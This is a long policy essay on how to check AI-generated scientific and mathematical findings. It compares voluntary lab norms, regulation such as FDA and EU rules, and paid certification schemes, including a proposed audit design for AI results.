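Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes three ways OpenAI tried releasing results on 26 October. It published the mathematics for anyone to explain. It also published the computer science, but asked a group of experts to write explanations, including the scientists whose hypothesis the model's result, if correct, disproves. It left the release of the physics to a second group. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit, and made the expert groups responsible for crediting earlier work.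 AGMAI had asked laboratories to credit earlier work themselves rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards.

The delay in publishing the Yang–Mills proof was the clearest breach of the request for prompt release. Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that AGMAI called for immediate publication, but the physicists released the written proof only about a month later. AGMAI could do nothing about the delay except complain in public.

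The recommendations probably still had some effect. In October OpenAI said how many other problems it had tried, as AGMAI had asked, which it had not done in August. OpenAI mostly followed the advice that required it to give up little, and resisted advice that would have revealed more about its model or restricted how it used the model.

Hairer's worry about publicity also proved reasonable. Engadget wrote that AGMAI had confirmed the October results, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. A company can gain credibility by consulting independent advisers even if it doesn't take all their advice.

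### Whether other laboratories have accepted the rules

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are not known to have publicly accepted the recommendations. Some of their practices match them, though this may be coincidence. According to ETV Bharat, Meta announced in the autumn that mathematicians had used its Muse Spark model to help write six papers solving five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, so other researchers could use the same tool.

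Anthropic released one result with unusual care before AGMAI existed. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anthropic says in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that two of its mathematicians checked the paper and wrote a short explanation for experts. Claude also produced a formal proof, and two outside specialists examined the paper. These steps are much easier for one result than for 372 groups of results, and AGMAI would still have objected to the unreleased model.

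Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, took a different approach in November when he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released a formal proof but no version for people to read, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*. An early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he didn't want to publish an "unreadable travesty". He announced the result on his personal website, so it isn't clear whether a norm for laboratories would apply. If employees can release results independently, a norm needs to cover them as well as the few companies they work for.

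According to Infobae, Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic also pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions. This supports human understanding, but Tao objected that the company chooses who writes the paper. AGMAI wanted outside institutions to make such decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each pledged $5 million to a fund at the Simons Foundation, which supports mathematical research, but the fund pays for access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in her native Romania can apply.

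Leading mathematicians discussed these problems at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. Hindustan Times reports that many felt the laboratories weren't keeping their promises of transparency. Infobae says the meeting produced no joint statement or date for further talks with the companies.

### Refusing to cooperate

The Association for Human Mathematics wants mathematicians to stop helping OpenAI altogether. In a statement about the 6 October release, AHM (2026) objected that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's opening request and called the publication of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". The Indian Express reports that the association has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical writing generated by AI.

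If enough mathematicians joined a boycott, they could become gatekeepers, because a company needs experts to explain its results and vouch for their importance. According to Hairer, nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the Fields medallists' declaration by 22 September, but the association has less than a tenth as many members. OpenAI still found prominent experts for its October groups. Mathematicians who refuse also give up early access to the results, while colleagues who accept can be the first to explain them. A small boycott may therefore hurt its members more than it hurts the company.

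### Giving less credit for being first

Another approach is to change what mathematicians gain by proving a result first. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes giving less weight to first proofs, particularly when AI tools can produce them easily. Universities would give more credit in hiring and promotion for clear explanations, formal proofs, new questions and shared databases. Authors would remain responsible for their claims even after software had checked them.

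A university department can adopt these proposals without any AI company's consent. In the two-laboratory race, they would narrow the gap between first and second prizes and so reduce the gain from skipping checks. They would also reward people for the work missing from OpenAI's October release.

Some mathematicians already compete in this way. After OpenAI released a proof about Landau–Siegel zeros (hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers), others began posting simpler versions, which are also easier to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened the argument to three pages, building on a version that Ben Green of Oxford had obtained with OpenAI's Astra model.

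These rewards have much less influence on AI companies because they don't compete for university jobs. If OpenAI mainly wants a reputation for having the best AI, giving less academic credit for being first won't slow it down. The Harvard proposals could protect checking among mathematicians even if they do nothing to restrain the companies.

### A promise made alone

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its rivals had never matched that promise. Anthropic changed the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

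This fits the prediction of the two-laboratory race for a one-sided commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma version, a laboratory that keeps checking while its rival skips checks expects 20, but could get 45 by skipping them too, so the longer the rival skips, the more the laboratory loses by keeping its promise.

The case is only an analogy, because the pledge concerned the development of powerful AI, not checks on scientific findings. A company that paused could lose its place in the market, whereas formalising the Navier–Stokes proof took OpenAI 17 hours. A laboratory may well keep up a quick check even if its rivals don't, as OpenAI has done with formal proofs of its most prominent results, because the check also protects its reputation. Anthropic's rivals had also not agreed to pause, so the change to its pledge doesn't show that a mutual agreement would fail.

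A laboratory could avoid the disadvantage of acting alone by making a conditional promise. For example, it could offer to publish its prompts with every mathematical result once named rivals agreed to do the same. Anyone could then check whether each laboratory had kept its promise.

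## What regulation can enforce, and where it stops

A law binds laboratories that never agreed to it, whereas a conditional promise has no effect if rivals reject it. Officials can enforce the law with fines or by keeping a product off the market. A regulator's refusal is also harder to get around than a journal's, because a company rejected by the FDA has no other American drug regulator to apply to.

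### Using a finding and announcing it

Laws of this kind usually apply when someone sells or uses a finding. A company needs permission to sell a drug, a pesticide or a high-risk medical device, and European law bars the sale of many chemicals until the maker has registered safety data. Nobody needs permission to announce a discovery, which is mostly sensible because the harm usually comes from use, and a government that approved announcements would be censoring science. As a result, these laws have little effect on the race to announce a discovery first.

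The main exceptions are false statements that help sell something or raise money. In 2002 the company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune had cut deaths by 70% among some patients with a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal, and the figure came from a group of patients the company had picked afterwards. A jury convicted the former chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud in 2009, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. Such prosecutions are rare, and an honest mistake in a proof would not lead to one.

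### What the EU's AI law exempts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. It also exempts research on an AI system before the system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It separately exempts military use.

The word "sole" limits the first exemption. A model that a university builds only to predict protein shapes is exempt, but a general chatbot is not, even when a chemist uses it for research. The chatbot's maker must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is powerful enough, the maker must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. None of these duties requires anyone to check that the chatbot's proofs or analyses are correct.

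The Act requires accuracy checks for uses it classes as high-risk. For example, a firm that turns a research finding into software for screening job applicants must test the software, keep records and provide human oversight. Trading strategies are not on the high-risk list. Other laws, such as those on drug trials, still apply to research that the Act exempts. The exemption removes little verification of science because the Act never required much.

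### Inspecting the laboratory

In the early 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, ran perhaps a third of all toxicology tests in the United States. Its clients made drugs, pesticides and other chemicals, and regulators relied on its reports. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA scientist, noticed suspicious results in a rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators found invented data and records that did not match the animals. Auditors later examined 867 of the laboratory's studies and found 618 (71%) invalid. A jury convicted three former managers in 1983.

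The FDA responded with a set of rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which took effect in 1979. A laboratory must write a plan before each study, put one person in charge, keep the raw data and record every change. A quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study must check the work, and government inspectors can compare the report with the records. The rules make fraud harder to hide, but they can't improve how well a rat study predicts effects in people.

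Strict rules in one country could have sent the testing to another. In 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on mutual acceptance of data, which requires each member to accept safety data from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory follows the OECD's test methods and Good Laboratory Practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. Members later agreed to run national inspection programmes and let inspectors from other countries evaluate them. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the agreement.

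Suppose a careful study costs $1 million and a careless one $600,000, and a company wants to sell a pesticide in five countries. If each country requires its own study, the company pays for five, and a lax rule at home saves it $400,000. Under mutual acceptance, one careful study is enough for all five countries. The company would need that study to sell abroad even if its home country accepted a careless one, so the lax rule saves an exporter nothing. It still saves money for a company that sells only at home.

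The agreement also gives governments a reason to keep inspecting properly, because other members could refuse data from a country's laboratories if it stopped. The OECD estimates that the agreement saves about €309 million a year in total, mostly by avoiding repeat tests. It works much better than a norm among laboratories because each country can check the others' inspectors and reject data it has reason to distrust.

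Inspectors see only a sample of studies, so some fraud will get past them. But regulators can reject data from specific firms. In May 2025 the FDA said it would reject all data from two Chinese testing firms, after finding that some of their results for medical devices were false or otherwise invalid. The House proposal on drug trials, by contrast, would reject data from every laboratory in China for some applications.

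A similar scheme could work for AI-assisted analysis of drug or chemical safety. Laboratories would keep the data, code, model version and instructions, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the analyses. That should be easier than rerunning a rat study, provided the company that owns the model keeps the old version available.

### A duty that the FDA rarely enforces

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors can delay posting some results for products the FDA has not yet approved. The law lets funders withhold grants and allows daily fines for continued violations. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day and has since risen with inflation.

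Nicholas DeVito and colleagues examined 4,209 trials whose results were due in 2018 and 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 64% of the trials, but had met the deadline for only 41%. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that about half of 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not met the reporting requirements. NIH had continued to fund some of the researchers responsible.

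The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By early 2025 it had sent only a handful and had not publicly fined anyone. Sponsors who receive a preliminary warning letter usually post the missing results, so the agency could probably get many more results posted by sending more letters.

The maximum fine is large enough to deter simple neglect. At $10,000 a day, a year's delay would cost a sponsor $3.65 million. If posting results takes 40 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $4,000, a sponsor that expected even a 1 in 900 chance of that fine would do better to post them. But if disclosing a bad result would cost a company $10 million in sales, even a certain one-year fine would not be enough to make it disclose. The low rate of reporting therefore comes mainly from the lack of enforcement, though enforcement would be less effective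 when a company would lose more from disclosure than from the fine.

### Early use in return for later trials

The FDA's accelerated approval route, created in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better. The company must show that the drug has an effect on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It must usually run a confirmatory trial after approval, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails.

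The table combines a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general with a 2024 study by Ian Liu and colleagues, who followed cancer approvals for more than five years.

| | All approvals since 1992 | Cancer approvals, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 278 | 46 |
| Converted to full approval | About 50% | 63% |
| Withdrawn | About 13% | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 37% | 15% |

Early approval accepts the risk that some drugs won't work, so withdrawals don't show that the scheme has failed. The delays are more worrying, since 35 of the 104 unresolved approvals in the first column had at least one trial past its original deadline. Even full approval doesn't mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues found that only 43% of the 46 cancer approvals had led to such evidence, because the FDA had converted others to full approval on the basis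 of further surrogate results.

A company has a good reason to be slow in completing a confirmatory trial. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year, and there is a 20% chance that the trial will fail and end its sales. Each year of delay is then worth 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million to the company on average. Patients also have less reason to join the trial once they can get the drug from their doctor.

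Congress tried to fix this in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug. Companies must also report progress every six months. Earlier experience supports the first change. Among cancer approvals that the FDA withdrew or companies gave up, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't.

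The reform appears to matter. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab, and the company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. The previous month, the agency had used the new procedure for the first time, to withdraw the cancer drug Pepaxto about two and a half years after its trial failed. Under the old procedure, Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for about four years after its trial failed. Two cases are too few to show that the new procedure is generally faster, though, and most drugs approved since the reform have not had time to complete their trials.

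Of the three rules, accelerated approval is closest to what AI laboratories want, which is to release results first and check them later. To the extent that accelerated approval works, it does so because the FDA can stop future sales. Mathematicians who ask a laboratory to explain a proof it has already announced have no comparable way to enforce the request. A rule like this would therefore suit an AI-designed treatment much better than a theorem.

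### The argument between Amodei and Sacks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for regulating the development of powerful AI by law in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports his reasoning that even if most companies operate safely, "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public. Amodei welcomed the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House in September, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But he did not think it was enough, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

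If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, the chance that all ten keep it is only 60%. Amodei therefore wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company, and to let the government block training or release. He also wants legal limits on how fast AI improves, including a wait before companies use a much more capable model to build its successors. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days voluntarily, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. A company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to wait too.

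David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He said the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers can't, according to Ya Libnan. A $5 million compliance bill would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for one with $10 million. Sacks had also compared an earlier version of the plan to a vehicle licensing office, where models would wait for approval while China moved ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

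Much of the dispute is about which companies the law would cover. Sacks says a bill that Anthropic is promoting would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that training leading models takes about 100 times as many. Sacks warns in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* that a start-up could face all the rules merely for adapting a freely available model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

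Anthropic's published framework is narrower. It covers a developer above that threshold only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The start-up in Sacks's example would normally be exempt under this framework, though the bill he was criticising may differ. In October he had said that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). One way to limit the law like this is to regulate large AI developers as businesses rather than regulate particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*.

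The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from writing one that reveals little. Compliance with the clinical trials law was easier to check, since anyone can see whether results are missing, and many sponsors still ignored it.

### How far the two arguments apply to science

Amodei's argument is strongest where one defector can cause a catastrophe, which most scientific errors can't. If 5% of laboratories skip their checks, their false findings waste time and money, but the other 95% still produce sound work, and buyers can avoid the worst offenders. Universal compliance matters much more for a finding about how to make a dangerous virus than for a theorem. In ordinary science, a law can still protect careful laboratories from losing to careless ones, even if it doesn't catch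 every violator.

Sacks's argument applies better, and the history of drug regulation supports it. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA regulation had badly damaged the research productivity of the smallest American drug companies. Large companies also lost some productivity, but they gained more from the reduced competition. The trial-reporting results fit this pattern, since sponsors with many trials can employ people who know the rules.

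His remedy suits scientific findings less well. An exemption for small developers makes sense if only the largest can build the most dangerous models, but a wrong drug dose kills just as many patients when it comes from a small company. It is better to make the check less expensive for small companies than to drop it. The FDA already waives the fee for a small company's first drug application but still requires the same evidence. Contract laboratories also help, because a small company can pay for one study without building a facility that meets Good Laboratory Practice.

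In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, a view that also applies to science. But in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that full FDA approval shields makers of high-risk medical devices from many state-law claims. Since checks miss some errors, such a shield gives companies less reason to keep looking for problems after approval.

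### Where a rule can be avoided

A company will meet a strict country's rule if

profit from selling there > extra cost of meeting the rule.

Suppose the extra trials cost $100 million. A country where the drug would earn $2 billion can require them, and companies may then use the results everywhere, as in the California effect. If a country where the drug would earn only $50 million required them, companies would stay away. That country can still rely on trials that a larger country has required, or join other countries in a scheme such as mutual acceptance of data.

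Whether size helps also depends on what has to cross the border.

| What crosses the border | Example | Can a large market enforce its rule? |
|---|---|---|
| A product | A new drug | Yes, by refusing the product |
| Test data | A toxicology study | Yes, if it can inspect the laboratory |
| A decision about its residents | A score for a job applicant | Partly, if it can find and punish the user |
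| A patient | Someone seeking an unapproved treatment | Rarely |
| An idea | A theorem or a trading strategy | No |

The AI Act tries to deal with the third case by covering companies outside the European Union when people use their systems' output inside it. A firm can't avoid the Act just by screening European applicants from abroad. But officials first have to find out about the screening, and a firm with no European assets may be hard to fine.

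Companies can avoid a country's regulations most easily when the people at risk travel too. In 2016 Rational Vaccines, an American company, tested an experimental herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, without oversight from the FDA or an ethics committee. The FDA could protect later buyers by keeping the vaccine off the American market, but it couldn't protect the participants in time. In 2023 another American company, Minicircle, was offering an experimental gene therapy for about $25,000 in Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras. It didn't need the American market as long as customers would fly to Honduras.

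A government's control of a large market also protects a rule only as long as that government keeps the rule. The FDA made one pivotal trial its default without a change in the law, which lowered American standards more directly than any foreign country could have. Government orders can be even less stable. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They favour a statute and an expert agency. A statute is slower to change, which protects useful checks when a rival moves faster but also preserves wasteful ones. Congress could therefore require the agency to publish evidence of what each check catches before deciding whether to keep it.

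## What paid certification does under competition

A buyer can insist on a check that no law requires. A battery maker, for example, could refuse to license a new material until an outside specialist has tested it. A certifier is an organisation that does such checks for a fee and states whether a product or finding meets a standard.

Paid certification is appealing mainly because one check can serve many buyers. If 50 companies are considering the same finding and each test costs $10,000, testing it separately costs them $500,000 in total, while a certificate they all trust costs $10,000. The buyers don't have to be experts, and they can ignore a certifier with a bad record.

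The weakness of paid certification is that buyers rarely pay for the certificate, because anyone can use it for free once it is public. Credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until around 1970, when they began charging the companies whose debt they rated, partly because photocopiers had made ratings easy to share. A company that pays for its own rating wants a good one and can go to another agency if it doesn't get one. A certifier therefore needs both to keep buyers' trust and to please its clients, and more competition can strengthen either motive.

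### Easier passes at New York garages

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can offer an easier pass. The fee was $11 or $27, depending on the area, while servicing and repairing one car could bring in more than $2,000 a year. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and area.

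Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The effect varied with how easily a garage could cheat and how much it needed customers.

| Cars or garages | Change in pass rate for each extra rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
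| Established garages | +0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 points |
| Garages testing only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

The difference between older and newer cars comes from how many incomplete self-checks the test allowed. A mechanic can erase a car's fault records, but this also resets self-checks that the car completes only after more driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two self-checks incomplete, and newer ones with only one, which made it harder to cheat by erasing the records. Competition seems to have corrupted the test only where cheating was easy. By the same reasoning, certifiers could safely compete to run formal proofs through Lean, because none of them could offer an easier pass. But they could still be lenient when judging whether the formal statement matches the theorem.

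New garages responded most strongly to rivals, but they weren't the most lenient overall. With no rivals nearby, they passed fewer cars than established garages did. On these estimates, they would pass more than established garages only with five or more rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6.

Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues don't claim to have proved that competition caused the leniency, though the comparisons in the table make other explanations less likely. The effect of an extra rival is also small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies estimating that 20–50% of the cars that should have failed an older exhaust test passed fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.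 Reducing the number of certifiers would therefore leave much of the problem in place. A client can pressure a certifier that has only one rival.

### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a smaller rival, then increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P responded in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

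Where Fitch gained more of the market, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

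Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so defaults there were probably not harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation is worth protecting only if it will bring large profits later, and a new rival reduces those profits. It can also take years for a default to expose a rating agency's mistake. Mistakes in many scientific findings can also take years to emerge, so their certifiers would be similarly tempted to risk their reputations for immediate profit.

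Later studies reached different conclusions about whether competition was responsible. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

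Competition can improve behaviour in other industries. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports research finding that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. But those firms' customers want a good product, while a certifier's client may want a favourable verdict even if its product is bad.

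### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can also fail without favouring its client. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled most of its breast implants with cheap silicone not approved for medical use. European law required a certificate from an independent body of the company's choice, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

TÜV examined PIP's design documents and quality system, and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It always announced its visits, so PIP's staff could hide the unapproved silicone. TÜV didn't test finished implants or examine the purchasing records that could have exposed the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

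A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, but courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had been negligent. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that, under the old rules, certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices but did have to act on signs of trouble. A new law adopted that year requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

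The PIP case isn't evidence that competition made TÜV lenient. A better test came in 2012, when journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and approached several European certifiers. At least one was willing to approve the design. A manufacturer needed only one certificate to sell throughout the European Union, so a single careless certifier could approve a device that all the others would reject.

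### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the state already licensed auditors, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the licence of any who filed false reports.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether changing the auditors' incentives would work better. With the regulator, they randomly assigned 473 factories to either the usual system or a new one, which ran for two years.

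| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A common fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Re-checks | None until a final comparison | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

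Factories usually paid auditors 24,000 rupees (about $480), but an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Auditors probably invented many readings. Under the usual system, they reported 73% of readings for one air pollutant as just below the legal limit. Independent engineers who visited the same factories found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so other factories had less reason to clean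 up.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fixed fee from a common fund, the re-checks or the reward for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues introduced all four together because they had too few factories to test each separately. Auditors reported higher pollution as soon as the rewards began in the second year, which suggests that the rewards helped, but that comparison was not randomised.

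They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that results might weaken over a longer period if auditors began to collude with the people re-checking their work. The common fund came from money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would keep paying into one.

### A design for AI-generated findings

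A certification scheme for AI-generated findings could copy most of this package:

- **Assignment:** A body that sells neither findings nor certificates, such as a research funder, picks a qualified certifier at random. It excludes certifiers with ties to the laboratory or its rivals.
- **Payment:** The laboratory pays a fee into a common fund before it knows the verdict. The fund pays the certifier enough to do the work properly, with higher rates for longer or harder checks.
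- **Re-checks:** A second team repeats a random 5% of the checks without warning. It inspects the first certifier's records as well as the finding, and re-checks rejections as well as passes.
- **Wrong certificates:** Each certifier deposits money that it loses if it passes a false finding through dishonesty or neglect. Repeated failures remove it from the list.

The funder should also publish every verdict, so that a laboratory can't quietly resubmit a rejected finding until someone passes it. If certifiers use AI, the second team should use a different model or method, because similar models tend to miss the same errors.

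Random assignment will be difficult in small fields. If only three people can judge a proof, one may work for the laboratory and another for its main rival. The funder might have to pay a specialist from a neighbouring field to spend weeks learning the subject. This would take longer and cost more, but the fund would pay the extra cost, so it would not give the certifier a reason to hurry.

Re-checks alone may be a poor way to catch a lazy certifier, because most of the findings it passes without checking will be correct. One solution is to send certifiers a few findings with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

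### The penalty for a false pass

Suppose a certifier earns $10,000 for each finding and an honest check costs it $6,000. A second team re-checks 5% of findings and recognises 80% of the false ones. A certifier that knowingly passes a false finding then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of exposure. The penalty will deter it if

penalty > gain from the false pass / 0.04.

In an ordinary market, a certifier that fails the finding might lose the client. If the client brings five findings a year, at a profit of $4,000 each, the certifier would lose $20,000 in the first year. To outweigh that loss, the penalty would have to exceed $500,000, or 50 times the fee. Random assignment removes this motive to pass the finding, since the certifier gets the same amount of work whatever it reports.

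The certifier could still take a bribe or skip the check. Skipping saves $6,000, and if 15% of findings are false, re-checking only the verdict would expose the skipped check just 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.6% of the time. If the second team also inspects the certifier's records and can always tell when the work is missing, the chance rises to 5%.

| Temptation | Gain | Chance of exposure | Penalty needed |
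|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a false finding to keep a client | $20,000 | 4% | $500,000 |
| Pass a false finding for a bribe | $5,000 | 4% | $125,000 |
| Skip the check, if re-checkers see only the verdict | $6,000 | 0.6% | $1 million |
| Skip the check, if re-checkers also see the records | $6,000 | 5% | $120,000 |

Under the proposed design, a deposit of $150,000 would deter skipped checks and bribes of up to $6,000. The re-checks would add about $500 to the cost of each finding, assuming each re-check costs as much as the original certificate. If the second team wrongly condemned 2% of honest certificates, an honest certifier would lose an average of 0.05 × 0.02 × $150,000 = $150 per certificate. Certifiers could afford this, but they would need a way to appeal.

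A large certifier might not need to post a deposit, because a year's suspension would cost it more than any penalty needed under the proposed design. A certifier that handled 200 findings a year would lose $800,000 in profit, while a new one with ten would lose only $40,000. AI may make it cheap to start a certification business, which could bring in many new certifiers with little to lose. Requiring a deposit would keep out some honest newcomers, but the funder could lend them the money or re-check more of their work until they had a record.

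Re-checking 5% of certificates isn't enough to deter bribery when a laboratory has a great deal to gain. A laboratory that stood to gain $1 million from a false certificate could offer a bribe far above $6,000. Hiding the certifier's identity until the verdict would make bribery harder. But even if every certificate were re-checked, deterring a $1 million bribe would take a penalty of $1.25 million. For a drug dose, an independent replication and a regulator's approval would be safer than a certificate with occasional re-checks.

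A penalty for false passes also gives certifiers a reason to reject anything doubtful. The proposed re-checks of rejections would expose this, but would discourage it only if wrong rejections were penalized too. That penalty could be smaller for findings in the lower risk tiers, where people can easily reverse a delay.

Unlike a replication bounty, the scheme would pay for a check before buyers relied on the finding. A funder could pay for certificates for findings that people want to use immediately and offer bounties for those that become important later.

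### California's laws and existing services

California created a legal framework for checking AI in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the United States (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). California laws usually take effect the following January (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

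Both laws concern AI systems, not the findings those systems produce. A verifier could assess whether a model is likely to help someone make a weapon without checking any of its proofs, and the result would not show whether the model's theorems are true.

The registry may still be a useful start, because a scheme for certifying findings would also need a list of qualified, independent people. But Gujarat had licensed auditors and rules on independence before the experiment, and its auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, California's standards will have to counter the same incentive. The state could test cheaply whether they do by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of assessments.

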